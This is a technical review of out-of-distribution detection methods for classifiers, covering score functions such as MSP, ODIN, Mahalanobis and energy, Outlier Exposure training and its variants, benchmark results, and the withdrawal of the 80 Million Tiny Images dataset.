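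In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), MaxLogit and energy lost their advantage over the MSP when training was split into more successive stages, called tasks. The classifier learned 200 bird species. With five tasks, the AUROC was 84.2% for MaxLogit, 83.8% for energy and 79.3% for the MSP. With twenty tasks, the MSP led with 79.6%, followed by MaxLogit at 78.1% and energy at 73.4%. One possible reason is that logits learned at different stages are no longer on a common scale.

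### ODIN: a higher temperature and a small change to the image

Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. ODIN first divides the logits by a high temperature *T*, often 1,000, and computes the top probability *S(x; T)*. It then works out how each pixel affects that probability, and moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it:

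*x̃* = *x* + ε · sign(∇_x log *S(x; T)*)

Finally, it runs the altered image through the network and uses *S(x̃; T)* as the familiarity score.

The high temperature makes ODIN a close relative of MaxLogit. For *N* classes and a large *T*, the top probability is approximately

*S(x; T)* ≈ 1 / (*N* − (1/*T*) Σ_j (*z*_max − *z_j*))

which rises with the sum of the top logit's leads over the others. That sum equals *N* times the difference between the largest logit and the average logit. If the average is about the same for every image, ODIN without the pixel change ranks images as MaxLogit does. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise attributes ODIN's success to this return from probabilities to logits.

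The pixel change helps because the top probability is usually more sensitive to the pixels of normal images, so the same ε raises their scores more than those of anomalies. The change also requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on patches cut from ImageNet images, ODIN reduced the share of accepted anomalies from 34.7% to 4.3%, again with 95% of normal images accepted. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, a near-OOD task, the share fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

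### Mahalanobis distance: how far are the features from a known class?

Logits summarise a longer list of numbers, the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure familiarity there. They compute the mean feature vector *μ_c* of each class and one covariance matrix *Σ*, shared by all the classes, which records how features vary around those means. The score of a new input with features *f(x)* is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

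*M(x)* = max_c −(*f(x)* − *μ_c*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f(x)* − *μ_c*)

The inverse covariance scales deviations by how much the features usually vary. If features vary independently, a deviation of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 10, but 100 when it is 1. Features far larger than those of any training image make an input score as more unusual under this distance, but not under the largest logit.

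The full method adds two steps. It changes the pixels slightly to raise *M(x)*, as ODIN does for the softmax score, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. These steps account for much of its success. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the anomalies, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the anomalies at the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. ODIN detected 86.6%, and the Mahalanobis score with both steps detected 96.4%.

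Hendrycks and colleagues could not get the method to work with 1,000 classes because the covariance matrix was so close to having no inverse that the calculation failed.

### Reshaping the activations

Another group of methods changes the features before computing a score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes their common principle, which is to modify a network's activations as it runs and leave its weights alone. ReAct, one of the best known, caps every activation *h_i* in the second-to-last layer at a limit *c*:

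*h_i*′ = min(*h_i*, *c*)

One method caps the activations before the last layer computes the logits, which are usually used for an energy score. With a cap of 3, activations of 1, 2, 1 and 12 become 1, 2, 1 and 3. The idea is that unfamiliar images often activate a few units far too strongly, which inflates the logits, and that a cap set from normal images barely affects familiar ones.

ASH, short for "activation shaping", does almost the reverse. It sets most of the smallest activations to zero and keeps the largest. One version then multiplies the remaining activations by exp(*s*₁/*s*₂), where *s*₁ is the sum of the activations before the cut and *s*₂ is the sum after it. Cutting the two smallest activations in the example leaves 2 and 12, so the factor is exp(16/14), or about 3.1. DICE instead drops last-layer weights according to how much they contribute to the output, as *Ranked Activation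 Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains. All three methods require someone to choose how much to cut.

### May a detector see the test anomalies first?

ODIN's two settings, *T* and ε, led to a dispute about what counts as a fair test. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on them, and tested the best combination on the rest. The test images were new but came from the same source as the tuning images. Developers rarely have samples from the same source as the OOD inputs a deployed detector will encounter.

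Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their main comparisons for this reason, and the Outlier Exposure paper had already made the same objection. Lee and colleagues also objected that anomalous images are often unavailable in advance. They still used validation samples to choose the weights for their own layers, but they report that their method performs as well when tuned on training data alone. Zhang and colleagues list both the ODIN paper and Lee and colleagues' paper among those that tuned on test samples. Their own benchmark allows tuning on anomalies, but only from classes absent from the test.

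To test whether ODIN depends on knowing the anomalies in advance, Liang and colleagues tuned it on each of seven OOD datasets in turn and tested it on the others. With a CIFAR-10 network and shrunken ImageNet pictures as the anomalies, ODIN accepted 7.5% of them when tuned on any of six sets, including pure noise. When tuned on patches cut from scene photographs, it accepted 14.9%, still far below the MSP's 40.7%. Advance knowledge of the anomalies therefore explains little of ODIN's advantage in these tests, though they cover only small images. The best ε did vary with the anomalies, and for one CIFAR-100 network it was about twice as large for patches cut from scene photographs as for whole photographs shrunk to the same size.

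*Generalized ODIN* (2020) removed the problem by choosing ε from normal images alone. Hendrycks and colleagues later combined ODIN with MaxLogit in an appendix, and the mean AUROC rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.8% on ImageNet and from 85.8% to 86.5% on Places365. Their main tables compare MaxLogit with few strong alternatives and omit the energy score, so they show that MaxLogit beats the MSP on large datasets but not how it ranks among the newer scores.

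### Combining signals

Several recent scores use information in the features that the logits ignore. The last layer computes each logit from a weighted sum of the features, so any component of the feature vector at right angles to all the weight vectors has no effect on the logits, and MSP, MaxLogit and energy cannot detect a change in it. *ViM* (2022), an early example, measures how much of the feature vector falls outside the main directions of the training features, turns that residual into an extra logit for "unknown", and uses the softmax probability of the extra class as the anomaly score.

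*CORE* (2026) also checks the direction of the leftover part of the features. It splits the features into a component that determines confidence and a leftover component at right angles to it, and finds that the leftover component points in a characteristic direction for each class. The score puts the energy on a common scale with the cosine of the angle between the leftover component and its average for the predicted class, then adds the two. An image with large logits can still score as unfamiliar if its leftover component points in a different direction from that average.

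*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the Vendi Score, a measure of a collection's diversity. Researchers had previously used it to choose training examples by how much diversity each would add.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how fragile the classifier's decision is near a class boundary and how consistent its output stays when the image is transformed. It targets manipulated inputs that change the classifier's decision while preserving the one signal a detector uses. On such inputs, TriScore had the best mean AUROC in a comparison with 15 other post-hoc scores, but the attacks were not designed to defeat TriScore itself. On ordinary OOD tests, it was competitive with the others.

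## How does training on collected outliers teach a network to flag unseen ones?

In Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier on its usual data and, at the same time, on a large collection of other images or texts, penalising confident answers on that collection. This training changes the classifier's features, which matters because no score computed from a finished classifier can separate familiar and unfamiliar images whose features overlap. They then test whether confidence also falls on anomalies from sources not used in training.

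### The objective

Outlier Exposure adds a second term to whatever loss a model already minimises:

E_(x,y) [ *L*(*f(x)*, *y*) + λ E_x′ [ *L*_OE(*f(x′)*, *f(x)*, *y*) ] ]

Here *x* is a normal example with label *y*, *x′* is an outlier from the auxiliary collection, *L* is the ordinary training loss and E stands for an average over examples. The number λ sets how much the outliers count. The form of *L*_OE depends on the model and the detection score. For a classifier of *K* classes that uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the loss is the average of

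−log *f_y(x)* + λ *H*(*U*; *f(x′)*), where *H*(*U*; *p*) = −(1/*K*) Σ_k log *p_k*

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution *U*, which gives every class a probability of 1/*K*, to the network's output on the outlier. This term needs no label for the outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

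Suppose a network with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each of the other classes. The outlier term is then −(log 0.91 + 9 log 0.01)/10, or about 4.15. An even split gives the lowest possible value, log 10, or about 2.30. Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine probabilities of 0.01, so the term mainly penalizes the network for giving classes probabilities near zero.

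The gradient of this term with respect to each logit is the probability of that class minus 1/*K*. In the example, it is 0.81 for "ship" and −0.09 for every other class. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the "ship" logit down and each of the other nine up by a ninth as much. The gradient shrinks as the probabilities even out and reaches zero when all ten are 0.1. But training adjusts weights that also determine the output on normal images, so to keep both terms low, the network needs features that differ between real ships and the outliers it used to classify as ships.

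Training on outliers predates Outlier Exposure. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, used junk inputs to make a digit reader better at rejecting. The uniform target comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their "confidence loss" uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which differs from *H* only by the constant log *K* and so has the same gradient. A month before the Outlier Exposure paper, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the same loss as the "Entropic Open-Set loss". Salehi and colleagues credit Outlier Exposure with breadth, since it covered large images, text and density models, while the concurrent work had stayed with small images.

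### Fine-tuning on one collection, testing on others

In most of the experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a classifier in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned a copy with outliers for ten epochs, or passes through the normal training data. They used two epochs for text classifiers and five for the Places365 classifier. The outliers for the SVHN and CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures collected from the web. For Places365 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, they came from the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The outliers for the text classifiers were sentences from Wikipedia.

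The test anomalies came from different datasets than the outlier collections, and the researchers removed overlapping images from those collections. They chose λ without looking at the test anomalies, using noise and damaged versions of normal images, such as pictures cut into 16 squares and shuffled. They then evaluated the same fine-tuned network on every test set.

The table gives averages over eight to ten kinds of anomaly, before and after fine-tuning. The false-alarm rate is measured when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, or 90% for text.

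| Training data | False alarms: MSP | With Outlier Exposure | AUROC: MSP | With Outlier Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Posts from 20 discussion groups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
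| Questions of 50 types (TREC) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

On the paper's test mix of 500 normal inputs and 100 anomalies, the CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 48 false alarms instead of 175 while catching 95 anomalies. These gains are far larger than those from MaxLogit on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning barely changed the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate, which rose from 5.2% to 5.3%. Including outliers from the start of training lowered the error rate to 4.3% and the FPR95 to 6.2%, but it took longer and sometimes used more memory.

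The outlier term itself is a better score for the fine-tuned network than the MSP. If training pushes predictions on outliers towards an even split across classes, *H*(*U*; *f(x)*) measures how far the prediction for a new input is from that split. It uses the probabilities of all the classes, while the MSP uses only the highest. Switching to it cut the FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365. With only ten classes, the change was small, from 9.5% to 9.0%.

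### Real outliers and generated ones

Lee and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect enough outliers, because the possible anomalies are practically endless. They expected outliers close to the normal data to be the most useful, and illustrated this with two clusters of normal points on a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over a large square, the classifier stayed overconfident in areas around the clusters. When they scattered 100 outliers over a smaller square around the clusters, its confidence was high only on the clusters.

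Lee and colleagues generated such outliers for images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. Lee and colleagues added a term that rewards the generator for images on which the classifier's output is close to uniform. The usual GAN objective keeps the images near the training data, while the added term keeps them away from its dense regions, so they should end up along the boundary. The classifier and the GAN train in turns, and the classifier learns to give low confidence to whatever the generator currently produces.

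Hendrycks and colleagues ran this method using its published code. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and the FPR95 worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then brought the AUROC to 97.2% and the FPR95 to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, the GAN raised the AUROC from 67.2% to 69.3%, and fine-tuning on real outliers then raised it to 77.9%.

The final network had trained with both the GAN and the real outliers, so the experiment measures what real outliers add to generated ones rather than comparing the two directly. It also used the GAN code's default settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs on 1,000 images from each test source, which may explain some of the GAN's poor results. Still, a somewhat narrower network fine-tuned on real outliers alone reached an FPR95 of 9.5% on CIFAR-10, so the GAN evidently contributed little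 to the final network's performance.

### Other outputs and other targets

Outlier Exposure can also train an output that exists only to express doubt. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, attach a small branch to a classifier that produces a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. They compare its training to an exam in which a student may buy hints. During training, the class probabilities *p* move towards the correct answer *y* by an amount that depends on *c*, and low confidence carries a price:

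*p′* = *c p* + (1 − *c*) *y*, with a loss of −log *p′_y* − λ log *c*

This λ is a separate weight, which the method adjusts during training. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2. With *c* at 1, the loss is 1.61. Lowering the confidence *c* to 0.5 raises the adjusted probability to 0.6 and reduces the loss, including the penalty for the hint, to 0.86. If the classifier gives the correct class 0.95, the same hint raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. The branch therefore learns to predict which inputs the classifier will get wrong, without training on any outliers.

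Hendrycks and colleagues added a term that drives *c* towards zero on their outliers. This lowered the FPR95 from 38.7% with the branch alone to 20.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 66.9% to 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet, where the branch alone had been slightly worse than the MSP (64.3%). Using the same outliers with the plain MSP gave a lower FPR95 on both datasets, although the networks were not identical.

A more obvious design is to give the classifier an extra "none of these" class for all the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this performed worse than a uniform target. Dhamija and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits, using letters as the training outliers. They set the threshold so that 1% of characters from an unfamiliar script, Devanagari, passed as digits, then measured the share of real digits that the network still accepted and classified correctly. It was 8% for an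 ordinary classifier, 75% with an extra class and 96% with the uniform target. The two methods were nearly equal when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and half of CIFAR-100 supplied the training outliers. Tested against the other half of CIFAR-100, the uniform target scored 35% and the extra class 34%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little difference. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal network would learn from the Outlier Exposure loss with unlimited data. Its probability for class *y* would be

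*q(x)* *p_in*(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *q(x)*)/*K*

where *q(x)* is the probability that *x* comes from the normal data and not from the auxiliary outliers, and *p_in* is the ideal classifier for normal data. Take ten classes and an input for which *p_in* gives the top class 0.95. If *q* is 0.9, the network's top probability is 0.865, and if *q* is 0.1 it is 0.185. An ideal network with a reject class would give its top ordinary class *q* times 0.95, which ranks inputs in much the same way. Both methods mix a test of "normal data or training outlier?" with ordinary confidence about the class.

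When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave Outlier Exposure and the reject class the same network and training schedule, the two methods did about equally well. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, both accepted between 19% and 20% of anomalies on average over five settings, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier.

One recent result favours the reject class. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained classifiers for five conditions of apple leaves, with 1,600 varied photographs as outliers, and tested them on pictures of flowers. The AUROC was 42% for the MSP, 83% after Outlier Exposure and 99.9% with a reject class. A variant that trains on the energy score, pushing it down for normal images and up for outliers, reached 95%. The reject-class and Outlier Exposure networks were trained on the same outlier photographs, though Shah treats the reject class as an upper bound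 because it has labelled outliers. The difference in training procedure is probably more important. Shah retrained the reject-class network from general ImageNet weights, but fine-tuned the Outlier Exposure network from the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate.

Recent variants of Outlier Exposure replace the uniform target. If a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that an even split throws this information away. Their target is the network's own output, softened by a temperature learned during training. With logits of 4 for truck and 1 for each animal, the network gives "truck" 91%. A temperature of 3 would lower the target to 58%, whereas the uniform target would be 33%. Using the softened target lowered the FPR95 by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200.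 On CIFAR-100, it lowered the FPR95 by nine points for far-OOD inputs but by less than one for near-OOD inputs. This is odd, because resemblance should matter most when the anomalies are close to known classes.

In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply the outlier loss to the features instead of the class probabilities. They learn one small set of directions that reconstructs the features of normal images well and another that reconstructs the features of outliers well. The detection score is the difference between an input's two reconstruction errors.

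### Calibration when some inputs are anomalies

Researchers usually measure calibration on normal data, where every input has a correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed in an equal number of anomalies and counted every answer to them as wrong. A CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 95% of normal images is then right on fewer than half of the mixed inputs, and its average confidence should drop accordingly. Temperature scaling cannot produce this drop, because it fits its one constant to normal images.

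The researchers sorted predictions by confidence into groups of about 100 and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. For temperature-scaled classifiers, Outlier Exposure reduced the root mean square of these gaps from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10, from 22.3% to 4.8% on SVHN, and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100. The benefit would presumably shrink if anomalies were rarer, since fewer of the confident predictions would be wrong.

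Some of the remaining error arises because the top softmax probability *p* can't fall below 1/*K*, which is 10% with ten classes. Rescaling *p* to (*p* − 1/*K*)/(1 − 1/*K*) lets it reach zero. This cut the CIFAR-10 error to 6.7% but barely changed the CIFAR-100 error, since the minimum there is only 1%.

### How far do the learned cues carry over?

The training objective covers only the outliers in the auxiliary collection. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, *q(x)* separates normal data from those particular outliers, and an ideal network could do this by recognising the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect exposure to teach "a more conservative concept of the inliers". If the outliers have little in common, the simplest way to separate them from normal data may be to learn what the normal data share, which would also exclude new kinds of anomaly.

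If the outliers share a feature, the network can learn to detect only that feature. When Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Lee and colleagues found that the result can also depend on which of two datasets supplies the outliers. Training an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting scenes from 62% to 100%, because it could flag scenes as images that weren't house numbers. When they instead trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images as outliers, it learned to flag house numbers almost perfectly, but this didn't help it recognise scenes as outliers, and its AUROC for them fell from 41% to 35%.

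Dhamija and colleagues report a similar asymmetry for a network that classifies digits. Training with letters as outliers taught it to reject CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs as outliers did not teach it to reject letters. A network can tell a digit from a photograph by texture or colour alone, so it doesn't have to learn the shapes that separate digits from letters.

This problem is less severe with the large web collections used for the main 2018 results, but the gains vary greatly depending on the test anomalies.

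| Normal data | Test anomalies | FPR95: MSP | With Outlier Exposure | AUROC: MSP | With Outlier Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | Icons and emojis | 11.4% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% | 72.8% | 97.9% |
| Places365 | ImageNet objects | 86.3% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 86.5% |
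| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

The SVHN row is the best evidence that the training helps with unseen kinds of outlier. The detector improved on emojis, which look nothing like the natural photographs used as training outliers, and on photographs of letters. But the SVHN classifier was already a good detector, and house numbers differ from nearly everything else. When the anomalies are new classes of the same general kind as the normal data, two of the four tests show almost no gain. A Places365 classifier learned to flag noise, icons and house numbers, but it was no better at flagging a kind of scene it had never learned.

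In both near-OOD tests with large gains, the network had also trained on outliers from the same source as the test anomalies. The CIFAR images were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, which supplied the outliers, and the outliers and test anomalies for Tiny ImageNet came from the same parent collection. The researchers had removed the overlapping images, so the network had not seen the test pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues write on their code page that the learned heuristics "generalize to new distributions". They also offer a later, cleaned set of 300,000 outliers there, without images from the classes in CIFAR, Places and LSUN. The original collection was not filtered by class, so the network may have already trained on outliers of the same kinds as some of the "unseen" scenes.

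Bitterwolf and colleagues took their outliers from OpenImages instead, and their results fit this suspicion. At the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 50% of classroom scenes without Outlier Exposure and 0% with it. It still accepted 54% of CIFAR-100 images, down from 60%. A CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 81% of CIFAR-10 images without Outlier Exposure and 85% with it.

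## What must the training outliers be like, and what do they cost?

The choice of training outliers largely decides whether Outlier Exposure helps with new kinds of anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 photographs barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, and noisy copies of normal images also failed as outliers. They also gave a CIFAR-10 classifier outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes added almost nothing. The same kind of classifier scored 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images, so ten classes gave about three fifths of the gain from Tiny Images.

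Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that variety matters as well as size. The class experiment alone can't show this, because adding CIFAR-100 classes normally adds images too, at 500 training images per class. Comparing collections of equal size gives better evidence. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 were nearly useless as outliers, while 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as a larger sample. Even the main experiments often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, because the fine-tuning was so short.

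### How a network can cheat

A network can lower the outlier loss by using a trivial difference in format, just as it can with added noise. Suppose the normal text is all in lower case and the outliers are Wikipedia articles. A network can then recognise the outliers by their capital letters alone, but it will miss unfamiliar text in lower case. Hendrycks and colleagues removed this cue for one of their language models by converting the Wikipedia text to lower case and deleting characters that never occur in the normal text. In their text experiments as a whole, making the outliers more like the normal data significantly improved detection.

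Images have less obvious cues, such as how a dataset's makers cropped or shrank the photographs. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors trained on outliers from a separate dataset tend to overfit to such cues. It describes two methods, UDG and ETOOD, that use clustering to pick out the unlabelled images that belong to the known classes.

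Outliers that closely resemble the normal data leave a detector fewer easy cues, but it also needs easy examples. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers their network handled worst, it got better at detecting the hardest anomalies and slightly worse at detecting noise.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020, Bill Freeman and Antonio Torralba of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection they had created. The researchers Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic labels in it. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images carried one racial slur, and some photographs were pornographic and taken without consent.

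In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), the dataset's creators blamed the offensive images on an automated procedure that had collected images using nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. They said manual inspection could not guarantee that every offensive image would be removed, because the dataset held 80 million images of 32 by 32 pixels. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

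Outlier Exposure needs no labels for its outliers, so the slurs did not affect the training. But anyone who respects the request can no longer repeat the 2018 experiments on SVHN and CIFAR with the original outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a cleaned set of 300,000 images as a replacement. TIN-597, a set of shrunken ImageNet pictures whose classes do not overlap with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the usual test sets, is also commonly used. For classifiers of 200 ImageNet classes, Wan and colleagues use the other 800 classes as outliers.

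Training on TIN-597 may make some tests too easy. It consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures, as does Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets for a CIFAR-100 classifier. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, Outlier Exposure cut the share of near-OOD images accepted from 54.8% to 30.7%. Far-OOD images should be easier to reject, but the share accepted fell only from 58.7% to 54.8%. The overlap in source between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet is a likely reason for the larger improvement on near-OOD images.

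### Changing the loss

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, also fine-tune networks to separate the energies of normal images and outliers. For a normal image *x* and an outlier *x′*, the extra loss is

max(0, *E(x)* − *m*_in)² + max(0, *m*_out − *E(x′)*)²

where *m*_in is a low energy and *m*_out a higher one. With limits of −20 and −5, a normal image with an energy of −17 adds 9 to the loss, and an outlier with an energy of −6 adds 1. Images on the right side of their limit add nothing. The fixed limits also determine the overall level of the logits, which the standard classification loss leaves open.

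Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change both halves of the objective. Their method, OECC, adds two terms to the classification loss:

λ₁ (*A* − *c*)² + λ₂ Σ_x′ Σ_k |1/*K* − *p_k(x′)*|

Here *A* is the classifier's training accuracy and *c* is its average top probability on normal images, so the first term discourages confidence that exceeds accuracy. The second term pushes the probabilities on outliers towards an even split, as Outlier Exposure does, but measures the distance differently. For an outlier with a probability of 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each of nine other classes, the inner sum is 1.62, and half of it comes from "ship". In the original Outlier Exposure loss, nearly all of the penalty comes from the nine small probabilities.

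OECC lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from Outlier Exposure's 9.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. However, OECC's networks were fine-tuned for 15 and 30 epochs, while the Outlier Exposure figures match those from 2018, when the networks were fine-tuned for ten. Some of the improvement may come from the longer training.

### Making better outliers

Another group of methods alters the collected outliers or generates new ones. MixOE blends a normal image with an outlier pixel by pixel, and blends their targets in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% outlier has a target of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.03 for each of the other nine classes. These blends fill the gap between the normal images and the outliers. DivOE changes the outliers adversarially to extend the collection towards cases it lacks.

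VOS ("virtual outlier synthesis") needs no outlier collection. It estimates how the features of each known class are distributed, then samples artificial feature vectors from regions where that class is unlikely. A later method does the same without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. But these artificial outliers exist only as features. They cannot represent an unfamiliar picture that the network mistakes for a typical member of a known class, because such a picture's features lie in the middle of that class. DREAM-OOD uses a diffusion model to generate photorealistic outlier pictures, so the whole network can train on them.

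Shen and colleagues compared several of these approaches with their own method, RecOE, which learns separate sets of feature directions for normal images and outliers. The table gives the share of anomalies each method accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal images. Mahalanobis++, a recent version of the Mahalanobis score, uses no outliers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
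| MSP | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.2% | 66.9% |
| MixOE | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| DivOE | 11.7% | 60.1% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 36.3% |

On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ did better than every outlier-trained method in the table except RecOE, even though it ran on a less accurate classifier (68.7%, against about 76% for most of the fine-tuned ones). A good score on ordinary features can therefore work better than training on a large outlier collection. The CIFAR-10 column covers only scenes and textures, so it doesn't show how well the methods detect new kinds of object.

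Much of RecOE's success depends on a penalty that applies when the outlier directions reconstruct a normal image too well, or the normal directions reconstruct an outlier too well. Removing this penalty raised the share of anomalies accepted on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%. The outlier directions themselves matter less. On ImageNet, a version with directions only for normal images accepted 38.2% of anomalies, compared with 36.3% for the full method.

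RecOE's lead over Outlier Exposure is less clear when the outliers come from the same collection as the normal data. Shen and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used 800 others as outliers. RecOE accepted fewer anomalies than Outlier Exposure (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was five points lower, at 80.8%. They take this as evidence that RecOE's success does not depend solely on a diverse outlier set, but the smaller lead suggests that diversity explains some of its large advantage on ImageNet.

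The rankings change from one setup to another. On CIFAR-10, MixOE and Outlier Exposure are level in the table, but in Wan and colleagues' tests, MixOE accepted 33.8% of far-OOD images and Outlier Exposure only 13.1%. Wan and colleagues also tested DOE and DAL, which search for harder versions of the collected outliers. On CIFAR-100, both beat Outlier Exposure by at least seven points on far-OOD images but trailed it by at least four on near-OOD images.

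### The price in accuracy

Two recent papers that introduce detectors that don't use collected outliers criticise this dependence on the collection. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the kinds of outlier seen in training. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen collection may not match the fine distinctions in a near-OOD task, and that making one classifier handle many kinds of outlier can reduce its accuracy on normal data.

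Plain Outlier Exposure usually reduces classification accuracy only slightly. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on 200 ImageNet classes. More aggressive methods can reduce accuracy further. DAL lowered it to 93.0% on CIFAR-10, and DOE lowered it to 79.9% on ImageNet, although DOE's results varied considerably between runs.

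Li and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy on altered images of known classes. They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 alone and another on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 as outliers. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the training outliers. They then measured classification accuracy under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images differ from the training images. They used CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage such as blur and fog, and two other collections with the same classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% across these datasets.

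Lower confidence alone would not cause these mistakes. A network that gives "truck" a probability of 0.13 and every other class slightly less than 0.10 still classifies the image as a truck. Accuracy falls only if another class gets the highest probability. The uniform target does not train the network to keep the right class highest when it processes an altered photograph like an outlier.

The choice of outliers may have made this problem worse. STL-10's labelled photographs come from ImageNet, and CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet ones. The network had trained to give every known class equal probability on ImageNet pictures of other classes, and then had to classify ImageNet pictures of the known classes. If it had learned to recognise pictures from ImageNet, whatever their class, its accuracy would fall on these two tests in particular. CIFAR-10-C contains no ImageNet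 pictures, so a drop there is better evidence of a general loss of accuracy.

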